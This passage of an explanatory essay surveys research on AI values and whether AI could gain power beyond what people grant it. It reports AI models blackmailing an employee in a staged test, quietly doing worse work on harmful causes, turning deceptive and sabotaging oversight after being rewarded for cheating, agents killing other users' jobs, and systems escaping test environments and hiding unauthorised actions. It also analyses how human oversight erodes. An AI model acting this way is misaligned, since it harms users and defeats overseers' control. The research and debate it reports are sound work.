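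The figure also depends on the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, some made in answer to a bare question and others while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The order of the outcomes stayed broadly the same across settings, but the exchange rates between them changed by a median factor of 2.47, which would turn ten to one into about four to one or 25 to one. Choices about harm, self-preservation and fairness between groups were among the most sensitive to the setting.

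Some of that variation is reasonable, because the model writes the video script in its user's voice, as a good ghostwriter would. Still, a developer who checks a model's values with standalone questions can't assume that the results apply when the model is doing a task. It isn't clear that better models are more consistent. In a companion test on rankings of countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rankings significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between settings, against 15 of 60 for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model.

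Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models act on these preferences. They first ranked what seven models preferred, and the rankings correctly predicted about 94% of the choices that hadn't been used to fit them. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would pay for something the model ranked high or something it ranked low, such as saving lives in one country or another. Judges who didn't know which entry was which preferred the one written for the higher-ranked cause 51.2% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

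The models did have room to improve, because when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to try hard, the resulting entry won 76.8% of the time. So the null result is fairly good evidence that rankings like GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities are not goals a model works towards. A model that makes no extra effort to save the lives it ranks highest seems unlikely to plot for their sake.

In one case the consequences did affect the work. When winning would fund something harmful, the entries got worse and beat a version with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman had removed outright refusals, so the models apparently did the job, but less well. Developers had probably trained the models to oppose the harmful causes used in the test, so values that come from deliberate training may influence behaviour more than those a model absorbs by accident. Most people would approve of the value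 here, but perhaps not of a system that does worse work without telling its user.

The values a model learns may be closer to those of some cultures than others. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari and colleagues put questions from the World Values Survey to a GPT model and compared its answers with those of people around the world. The further a country was from the United States culturally, the less its people answered like the model, with a correlation of about −0.7. The model they tested is now outdated, and newer ones are harder to place. When Trhlik and colleagues asked French, Chinese and Claude models which countries had "better vibes" or more beautiful people, all of them tended to favour poorer countries of the Global South. But a model can favour a country without thinking like its people, so the earlier finding may still hold.

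### Bad code and stock villains

The character that developers select can also change very quickly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it a little further) on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious replies to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material. What the code implied about the assistant who wrote it therefore seems to matter.

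Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and found that training models on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects had the same effect. A model trained to give wrong advice on car maintenance told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than ridiculous advice.

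Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the network using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many "features", each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. Of 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The most effective one corresponded to a toxic persona. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the corrupted models suppressed them. A "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some models.

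AI models seem to learn villainous personas from human writing. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did similar work on four models whose weights are public. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

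A switch from a good character to an evil one probably doesn't fully explain why models give harmful answers after bad training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers told a model to play an evil character, and its harmful answers followed a different pattern from those that bad training produces.

About 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused, and malice that broad is also easy to notice. Wang and colleagues got a more worrying result when they rewarded a model for cheating on real coding tasks. The model became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but without the broad malice that would have exposed the problem. This is closer to how a dangerous system might arise by accident, because developers train their models on coding tasks all the time, and some of those tasks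 have loopholes.

### Teaching the reasons

The best-known example of bad character in commercial models comes from the blackmail test. In one version, an AI has access to a company's email and the job of serving American interests. It learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models from several companies threatened to expose the affair.

The researchers built the scene to tempt the models, and partly to make an impression. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (reposted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2026). The test is therefore little guide to how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, but it does show that ordinary safety training had left a gap.

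Kutasov and colleagues tried to close the gap. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three invented situations, which offered it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Then they trained copies of the model on different material:

| Additional training | Misbehaviour, average of three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenes in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
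| Similar scenes in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

Examples of good behaviour barely helped unless they came with good reasons. More surprisingly, conversations in which the AI advises a person facing a dilemma worked as well as scenes modelled on the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model never practises resisting temptation itself in these conversations. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why) and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

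These results are evidence against MIRI's claim that retraining changes a system's behaviour without changing much underneath. If retraining only ever did that, training in giving advice shouldn't have affected what the model did when its own survival was at stake. But other results from the same work support MIRI's claim. Training on scenes that resembled the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A model also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think, which suggests that it hadn't fully adopted the character.

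People inside Anthropic disagree about how well such training carries over. Lindsey (2026), a researcher at the company, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The December update also refers to recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

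A result from August is more hopeful. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic cautions that nobody checked whether the improvements last after extended reinforcement learning on other tasks.

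Lindsey's judgement is compatible with this result. Chen and colleagues worked on faults that someone had already described and knew how to measure, and such faults seem to be getting easier to fix. The recent incidents involved behaviour that ordinary training had failed to prevent, which is the kind of problem that would matter most in a superintelligence.

### Good agents in bad teams

Companies increasingly run AI agents in groups, and a group can behave badly even when each agent in it is well behaved. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found this across 12 tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

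In the main experiment, Claude models wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. The models were told to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test were sick and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The models therefore had to decide whether money or lives mattered more.

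A single agent mostly put lives first, but a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, often didn't. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, or roughly 16 more missed patients out of 28. With two weaker models, the gap was 5 points or less. The pattern didn't hold in a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender and had to weigh misinformation against page views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted the team's behaviour from how the model behaved alone, or from how a team did on another task.

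Psychologists would call the cause diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of bystanders to leave an emergency to someone else. Each programmer finished its own module, and often nobody ran the whole system on real data. When an agent in a team noticed that patients would die, it was more likely than a lone agent to treat this as someone else's problem. Averaged over the models, a lone agent detected 24 percentage points more cases than a team. The difference fell to about 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether anyone had tested the system, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked much less well on the news task.

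Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to give one agent responsibility for safety and the authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

The experiment treats the lone agent's choice as the right one, and a hospital administrator might disagree. The failures in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) are harder to defend, because everyone could have done better. Each agent served a different person, and all of them shared a scarce resource. In one setting, the agents worked for researchers who shared a computing budget. A single Claude Opus 5 agent acting for everybody achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team of separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30%, even though they could message one another.

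As the teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often killed or shrank other users' jobs without asking, 3.9 to 7.1 times per trial, while Opus 5 agents never did. In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 teams failed to book some urgent patients in time. Yet in 80% of the cases where the facts arrived piecemeal, one agent eventually had all of them.

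A few sentences of instruction raised the share of patients the clinic's agents handled successfully from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% that a single agent managed without those instructions. So the agents were able to cooperate but didn't do so unprompted. How badly these teams coordinated without instructions offers only a little comfort to anyone who fears that thousands of copies of a model might conspire, because the problem was so easy to fix.

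Both studies bear on the idea that machines will be safe because they inherit good values. An agent can serve its user loyally, or do exactly the task it was given, and still contribute to a result that none of the users wanted. If a superintelligence turned out to be a large organization of machines, good values in each machine wouldn't be enough to make it safe.

### From Claude to a superintelligence

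Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, thinks fairly well of current models. Posting as evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he imagined choosing between what Claude 3 Opus would want and what a typical human would want, each after full and informed reflection. He said the choice was close but he would probably pick Claude. He is still very worried about future systems.

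Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, separates ordinary situations from "dangerous inputs", in which an AI that went rogue would have a real chance of success. Nearly everything researchers know about models' values comes from ordinary situations. The blackmail in the experiments was fictional, and no actual patient went untreated. When bad behaviour would gain a model nothing, it might behave well because it has good values, because it has learned what graders like, or because it has no plans. Researchers can't easily tell these explanations apart with tests that have no real stakes.

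A superintelligence would probably also be trained differently. Developers increasingly train models with reinforcement learning on long tasks, which rewards whatever succeeds. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They tested mostly small and medium-sized models, and they say that aligning a superintelligence is still unsolved.

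The experiments can rule out some of the more sweeping claims on both sides. Developers do have some influence over what a model cares about, since a modest amount of well-chosen text changed how Claude acted in situations the text never mentioned. But learning from people doesn't by itself make a model reliably decent. The toxic persona also came from human writing, and training on 6,000 samples of insecure code was enough to bring it out.

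Better models may also be harder to study. In the blackmail test, researchers could read the model's reasoning. The model called its plan "an ethical gray area" there, then went ahead with it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. If that continues, researchers will more often see what a model did without being able to read why.

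## Whether a machine can do only what it is given control over

A machine with bad values can do harm only if it has some way to act on them. Many skeptics see this as a simpler safeguard than alignment. They say that an AI system, whatever its values, can act only through what people let it control, and they give three main arguments.

Pinker argues that being able to think doesn't make a machine able to act. In Popular Science he wrote that an AI with a will to power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people cooperated with it. It might design a better chip, but somebody would have to build the factory. He granted that we can imagine a malevolent computer that controls everything and resists tampering, and he advised against building one. The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* describes the AI in such stories as a villain too frail to do anything physical without a machine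 or an accomplice, which leaves it with persuasion, bribery and blackmail.

Another argument is that power comes from tools and institutions rather than intellect. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people owe their power to technology, not intelligence. The writer David Chapman makes a similar point about the history of our species.

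Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people who use AI can match AI acting alone. If so, a hostile system would face equally capable opponents who already controlled the factories, the money and the police.

### Counting an agent's options

Empowerment, a quantity from information theory, makes Pinker's claim exact. It measures how far an agent's actions can determine what happens later. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because they like to have options. The unit of empowerment is the bit, and each extra bit doubles the number of options.

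Formally, it is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions, A, to what its sensors register afterwards, S:

Empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

H(S) is the uncertainty about what the sensors will register, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the agent's action is known. The difference is how much knowing the action reduces the uncertainty, and empowerment is the largest value this difference can take over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart.

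In one of Salge and colleagues' examples, an agent in a maze can step north, east, south or west, or stay where it is. Five moves allow 5<sup>5</sup> = 3,125 sequences, or 11.6 bits, but many of them end on the same square. Even without walls, the agent can reach only 61 squares in five moves, so its empowerment is 5.9 bits, and walls reduce it further.

The number of actions therefore sets only an upper limit on an agent's empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the general rule that an agent choosing among *n* actions at each of *T* steps has an empowerment of at most *T* × log<sub>2</sub> *n*. It may have far less. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with a hundred actions that all have the same effect, whose empowerment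 is zero. If one action had a different effect, the agent's empowerment would be one bit.

A brain in a vat with no output has only one possible action, doing nothing, and the logarithm of one is zero. To that extent, Pinker is mathematically right.

Now suppose the brain is allowed to answer questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers allow 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, different messages, so the ceiling is 20 bits. Reading them all at one per minute, day and night, would take two years. A chatbot that writes 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a ceiling of 1,000 × log<sub>2</sub> 100,000, or about 16,600 bits. That allows 10<sup>5,000</sup> messages. Nearly all are gibberish, but even those that make sense are too many for anyone to check in advance.

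A very narrow output channel offers some protection. If an AI is allowed only to answer a single question with yes or no, its operators can decide beforehand what they will do in either case. But a yes or no can't describe a new drug, for example, so operators who relied on this restriction would give up most of the uses they built the system for.

### What a message can bring about

A bit is a choice between two futures. Someone who can either press a button or leave it alone has at most one bit of empowerment, whether the button rings a doorbell or launches a missile. A limit on empowerment restricts how many different messages a system can send, but the effect of each message depends on how people and machines respond to it.

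Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which a person has more bits but less success. They study the power of people assisted by a robot, but the same mathematics applies to any agent. The person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. In one setting, the person can flip any of seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals. With eight choices at each step (seven switches or none), there are 512 possible histories, or nine bits, but the person never reaches the goal. In the other setting, the switches are frozen, but the person can go straight to any of the four goals and succeeds every time. Only 13 histories are possible, or 3.7 bits, since the person reaches one of four goals at one of three steps or reaches none.

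Short messages can also do a lot of damage. The Slammer worm of January 2003 was 376 bytes long, or about 3,000 bits, less than a fifth of what a 1,000-token answer can carry. It infected tens of thousands of servers around the world within minutes, because they all ran database software with the same flaw.

When the number of possible messages is fixed, a more capable system has the advantage of choosing better among them. Suppose each of the million sets of yes-or-no answers would lead to a future that can be scored by how well it suits the AI's goal, and that these scores follow a bell curve. With the same 20 bits, an AI that can't predict how people will react would get an average result, while one that could predict every reaction would get the best of the million, nearly five standard deviations above the average. That is like picking the tallest of a million men instead of one of ordinary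 height. A real system would fall somewhere in between, since even a superintelligence would have trouble predicting people far ahead.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measured the influence that agents actually exerted, rather than the most they could have exerted. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between rods, every agent had the same moves, but stronger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally had more influence than smaller ones. When the researchers stopped asking one agent to reason in writing before each move, its measured influence fell from 0.29 to 0.09 bits. Power varied with capability even though the agents were given the same control, which is hard to reconcile with the view that power comes only from tools.

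They also tested agents on the administration site of a simulated online shop, where an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials scored about 0.27 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored roughly zero. The agent does the same thing in both cases, and only the shop's response differs. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accordingly treats empowerment as a property of the agent and its surroundings together. An operator who limits the agent's actions without knowing how the surroundings will respond has therefore limited only one of the two things that empowerment depends on.

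Low empowerment doesn't prove that a system is harmless, either. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't include indirect influence over what others believe and decide. Salge and colleagues also define empowerment to include only effects that the agent can sense. A system that answers questions and never learns how its answers are used would have an empowerment of zero, even if a government acted on all of them.

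### Whether effects stay within what people intended

A system can't affect anything without some channel to the outside world. The mathematics of empowerment confirms this, but it applies only to systems with no channel at all, which nobody can use. This claim is easy to confuse with a second one, that a system's effects will stay within what people intended when they gave it a channel. People could stop worrying about a machine's goals only if this second claim were true.

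A machine may be able to do more than it is given control over, because people permit actions with certain results in mind, and those actions can have other results. For example, an office that lets an AI send email has given it permission to produce text. The AI cannot sign contracts, unlock doors or transfer money itself, but some recipients can, and its effects could include anything its messages lead them to do.

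Song and colleagues came across a small example while testing agents on a copy of the discussion site Reddit. The experimenters meant an agent based on the Qwen2.5-32B model to stay on the copy, but in 40% of its runs on this test it went to outside websites, such as the real Reddit. The model was doing badly at its assigned tasks, and nothing suggests that it was trying to escape, so a system doesn't need to be hostile or very capable to leave the area its makers intended. The models that broke out of testing environments in the summer of 2026 were much more capable, and they got into other people's computers.

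Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give another example in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). To show that a technology's social effects are hard to predict, they write that some of the harm done by chatbots that flatter their users, including what people call "AI psychosis", surprised most observers. These chatbots could do little except send text to people who had chosen to read it, yet they had effects their makers hadn't planned. The guide also notes that many predicted effects, such as AI manipulating elections, had not materialized.

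So the second claim is false as a general rule. This removes a guarantee of safety, but it doesn't show that a takeover is likely, because a machine can have unintended effects without gaining power. The Qwen agent gained nothing by straying from its task, and users who lost touch with reality didn't give a chatbot control over anything by doing so. To take over, a machine would have to choose its effects deliberately and use them to gain more ways to act.

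### Humans and chimpanzees

People who fear superintelligence often answer the argument about tools by pointing to other apes. Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter?*, calls this the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas and humans split about ten million years ago, and the two species still share almost 98% of their genes. Yet humans run the planet, and gorillas' survival depends on what humans decide. Pinker, who rejects the argument, summarized it as the claim that since we used our moderate intelligence to domesticate or exterminate other animals, a much more intelligent machine would do the same to us.

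Chapman objects that the dates don't fit. For hundreds of thousands of years, he writes, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that greatly increased our power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and the industrial revolution almost certainly didn't happen because people had become innately smarter. Narayanan and Kapoor add that modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but would seem "superintelligent" to those ancestors because of their knowledge and tools.

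Chapman is right that a good brain doesn't bring power by itself, but he understates what early humans could do. With fire, spears and boats, they had reached every continent except Antarctica before anyone farmed. Chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate technology but have accumulated very little. Intelligence, or whatever lets human culture build up, therefore seems necessary for power but not sufficient.

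The long delay may also be weak evidence about machines. Our ancestors had to invent nearly everything they used, and for most of that time they could pass on their knowledge only by speech and example. A language model starts with much of what humanity has written down and can use existing tools, though it would still have to get physical things built.

Skeptics have a stronger objection to the comparison, which is that chimpanzees never controlled what humans could reach. Our ancestors had hands from the start and didn't need anyone's permission to make a spear. An AI begins with whatever access people give it, in a world that people already run. The apes are therefore good evidence that a more intelligent species can come to dominate a less intelligent one, but not that it can do so when the less intelligent one controls its access to the world. A clever adviser to a dull king is a closer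 comparison, since the adviser starts with no power except the king's attention. Some such advisers ended up running the country, and others were executed.

### Why the cleverest people don't rule

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that the most intelligent people aren't in charge. If intelligence brought power, we might expect them to be. Patel had been defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many domains, until someone objected that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, closely followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. The same definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, its link with power is weak, because physicists have that skill and don't run the world.

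Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy mislead us, because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. Outside games, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and it gives its president a lot of authority. Companies now train AI to be good at particular valuable tasks, such as coding, and Patel doubts that such skills bring much power.

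This is a good argument against the view that a machine that can prove theorems must also be able to rule. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which would by definition also be better than people at politics, negotiation and judging character. Humans also span only a narrow range of intelligence. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who is best, but hardly anyone of average height becomes a professional. Similarly, differences in intelligence among adults may matter little for power, while a much larger difference could matter a great deal.

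Patel notes that intelligence is more closely tied to success for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, but a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the nation does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave. But Britain had many people like him, which helped it build an empire.

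AI systems are more like a nation than a lone inventor in this respect, because their owners can run as many copies as they have chips for. In a reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader imagines thousands of nearly identical copies that combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, all pursuing the same goals. Human leaders spend much of their effort recruiting followers and keeping them loyal, but copies that already shared a goal wouldn't need to be persuaded.

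It is uncertain whether copies would cooperate so smoothly. In the experiments with teams of agents, copies of the same model often coordinated badly, although in a simulated clinic a few sentences of instruction largely fixed the problem. Copies also need chips and electricity, which people can withhold. But customers already pay to run an enormous number of copies at once, and they give each one a little control. If a model had a hidden goal, all of its copies might have it, and the relevant measure would be the total control people had given them.

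Patel expects automated companies to outcompete the rest in the ordinary capitalist way, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone else. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* likewise distinguishes a sudden catastrophe from a gradual one, in which AI systems accumulate power and resources until they control the future. Patel's argument makes the sudden version less plausible, but it barely weakens the case for the gradual one, because there the machines do acquire authority and trust.

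### People with AI against AI alone

Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. They regard tool use as part of human intelligence, so every improvement in AI also improves what people can do. They make an exception for chess, where speed of calculation matters so much that a human partner can hardly do better than to accept the machine's moves. When other work needs superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people keep control of the whole.

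In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor use the same idea to answer Alexander, who had argued that there is no evolutionary reason for humans to be as good at forecasting as it is possible to be. They reply that they never thought biology set the limit. Better polling improves forecasts, and so does better training, some of which may come from AI.

Persuasion matters more for a machine that has little physical power of its own and needs human accomplices. Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight to experiments in which a chatbot changes someone's opinion or persuades someone to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. They may well be right that AI won't be much better than trained humans at getting people to act against their own interests, but an accomplice doesn't have to act against his. He may be well paid, or may not know what his work is for.

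Mathematics looks like a growing exception to their view of human ability. But judging by Epoch AI's tests on its own work, people using AI still seem to do better than AI alone at much ordinary professional work.

The more serious difficulty is that equal ability doesn't mean equal control. In chess, the human partner keeps up by obeying the machine. *AI as Normal Technology* recognizes this problem, arguing that if a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, either the person ends up approving them without real scrutiny or a less safe competitor takes the business. In *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum understands Narayanan to expect that AI will take over most of the decisions of someone like Tim Cook, the longtime head of Apple. The critic asks what human brains will have left to do once machines replace them, as machines once replaced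 muscles. A chief executive who always takes the AI's advice may get the same results as the AI would, but the AI is making the decisions.

The argument also assumes that the AI people rely on will act in their interest. Narayanan and Kapoor argue reasonably that it usually will. Defenders can use AI to find security flaws in their own software and fix them before attackers find them, and Google has added language models to its testing tools for this purpose. A single rogue system would face thousands of systems working for its opponents. But if most of those systems came from the same few companies and shared the same fault, people couldn't count on them. Alignment is therefore still necessary, because the argument works only if some capable systems are trustworthy.

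### AI as normal technology

These arguments are part of Narayanan and Kapoor's broader view that AI is a normal technology. They mean this as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation for how we should treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because new methods have to become products, and then people and organizations have to change how they work.

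Narayanan and Kapoor divide the danger into two steps. More capability may give AI systems more power, and more power may lead to a loss of human control. They accept that capability is likely to keep growing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they rely on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to keep capable systems from gaining power, using methods that engineers already know, such as the principle of least privilege, which means giving a system access only to what its task requires. The guide concludes that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

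Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that research might show the risk to be zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The figure reflected their ignorance of its path, and further measurements ruled out an impact. It is useful to separate such risks from established ones, but calling a risk speculative doesn't make it small, and astronomers were right to take the 2% seriously until they had those measurements.

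On policy, they favour resilience, which means preparing society to cope with surprises. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, since that would concentrate power and make misuse by people more dangerous. They admit that this is a dilemma. If an uncontrollable superintelligence is possible, spreading the technology widely could release it, and if it isn't, restricting the technology could do harm with no benefit.

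The economic evidence so far is consistent with their view. In 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, the journalist Derek Thompson observed that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and pay were still rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently looked vulnerable. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the rival view, in which AI soon automates AI research, this leads to superintelligence, and the world changes radically very soon afterwards. The employment figures do not yet show any such change.

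But a slow economic effect isn't evidence that AI can't gain power it wasn't given. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic writing as oliviahelens objects that Narayanan and Kapoor go from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is like past technologies" without showing that the second follows. In 1988, computer worms guessed passwords by following steps a programmer had written, whereas an AI agent can work out for itself how to log in. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim in their guide that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But the models that broke out in the summer of 2026 were still in testing, so some of the risk arises before deployment.

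The essay also acknowledges limits to its theory. It leaves out military AI. It describes a world with AI much more advanced than today's but without superintelligence, which it considers incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. On what might come after that world, it says, "We do not know." So a skeptic can't use the essay to show that a superintelligence would be harmless if someone did build one.

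They also do not claim that AI will stay within its limits whatever people do. The guide holds that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" outside the systems themselves, so the argument is partly a recommendation. They expect market forces to help, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Companies therefore have a reason to keep control while the mistakes are frequent and visible. But as AI becomes more reliable at everyday work, the same forces will favour giving it more control.

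## How machines gain control over more

People worried about superintelligence mainly answer the granted-control argument by saying that a machine's control won't stay small. It can grow because people benefit from handing over control, because the machine persuades someone to give it more, or because the machine exceeds its permissions, as several AI systems did in 2026.

### When checking stops paying

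Suppose an AI settles claims for an insurance company, and an employee can check each decision for $1. If a wrong decision costs the company $1,000, checking saves money as long as the AI gets more than one claim in a thousand wrong. Below that rate, the company saves money by letting the AI decide alone. In general, even a perfect check saves money only if the error rate times the cost of an error exceeds the cost of the check.

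This calculation covers ordinary mistakes, which a company can count. It misses rare disasters, because a system that will do something ruinous on its ten-millionth decision may have an excellent record until then. It also leaves out harm to anyone the company doesn't have to compensate.

Competition may force companies to give up human oversight they would rather keep. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose business to faster and cheaper rivals. Employers also pay social security contributions and follow labour laws for people, but face few comparable costs for AI. Fewer people learn a skill once they expect machines to take it over, so a company that later wants people to check the machines' work may struggle to find any.

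### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence through this process, even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any attempt by AI to seize power. In their account, economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to work, pay taxes and fight wars. We rarely notice how much this need protects us, because it has always existed.

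Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Businesses make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. If machines did the work, the money would go elsewhere. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on investments or state benefits but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, businesses run by machines outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

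In the paper's simplified model, wages rise while machines take over some tasks, then collapse before machines can do every task. Rising pay for radiologists is therefore consistent with the theory, but it isn't evidence for it, since skeptics expect this too.

Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. Machines that write, recommend and read could keep such ideas alive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, and later models learned from what they wrote. A few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

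Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Officials and soldiers can refuse orders, and a population treated badly enough may revolt. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on machines for its police and army would have less reason to please its people. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue instead of taxes and have less need to listen to their citizens.

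Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. A government could replace lost wages by giving everyone an income from AI profits, but citizens would then rely on a government that no longer needed them. Companies could also spend their profits lobbying against rules meant to restrain them.

This is a strong answer to the granted-control argument because the two are compatible. Even if every machine did its job and stayed within its permissions, people could still end up unable to change the result. Each company or government might make a reasonable decision about what to hand over, but nobody would have decided how much control to hand over in total.

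It is less certain whether people would let this continue. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that both assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose influence. This is a strong assumption, because a gradual process gives the people losing influence time to object while they can still vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the process would weaken the institutions through which people might object.

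The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it was a democracy before it found the oil. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs hardly anyone.

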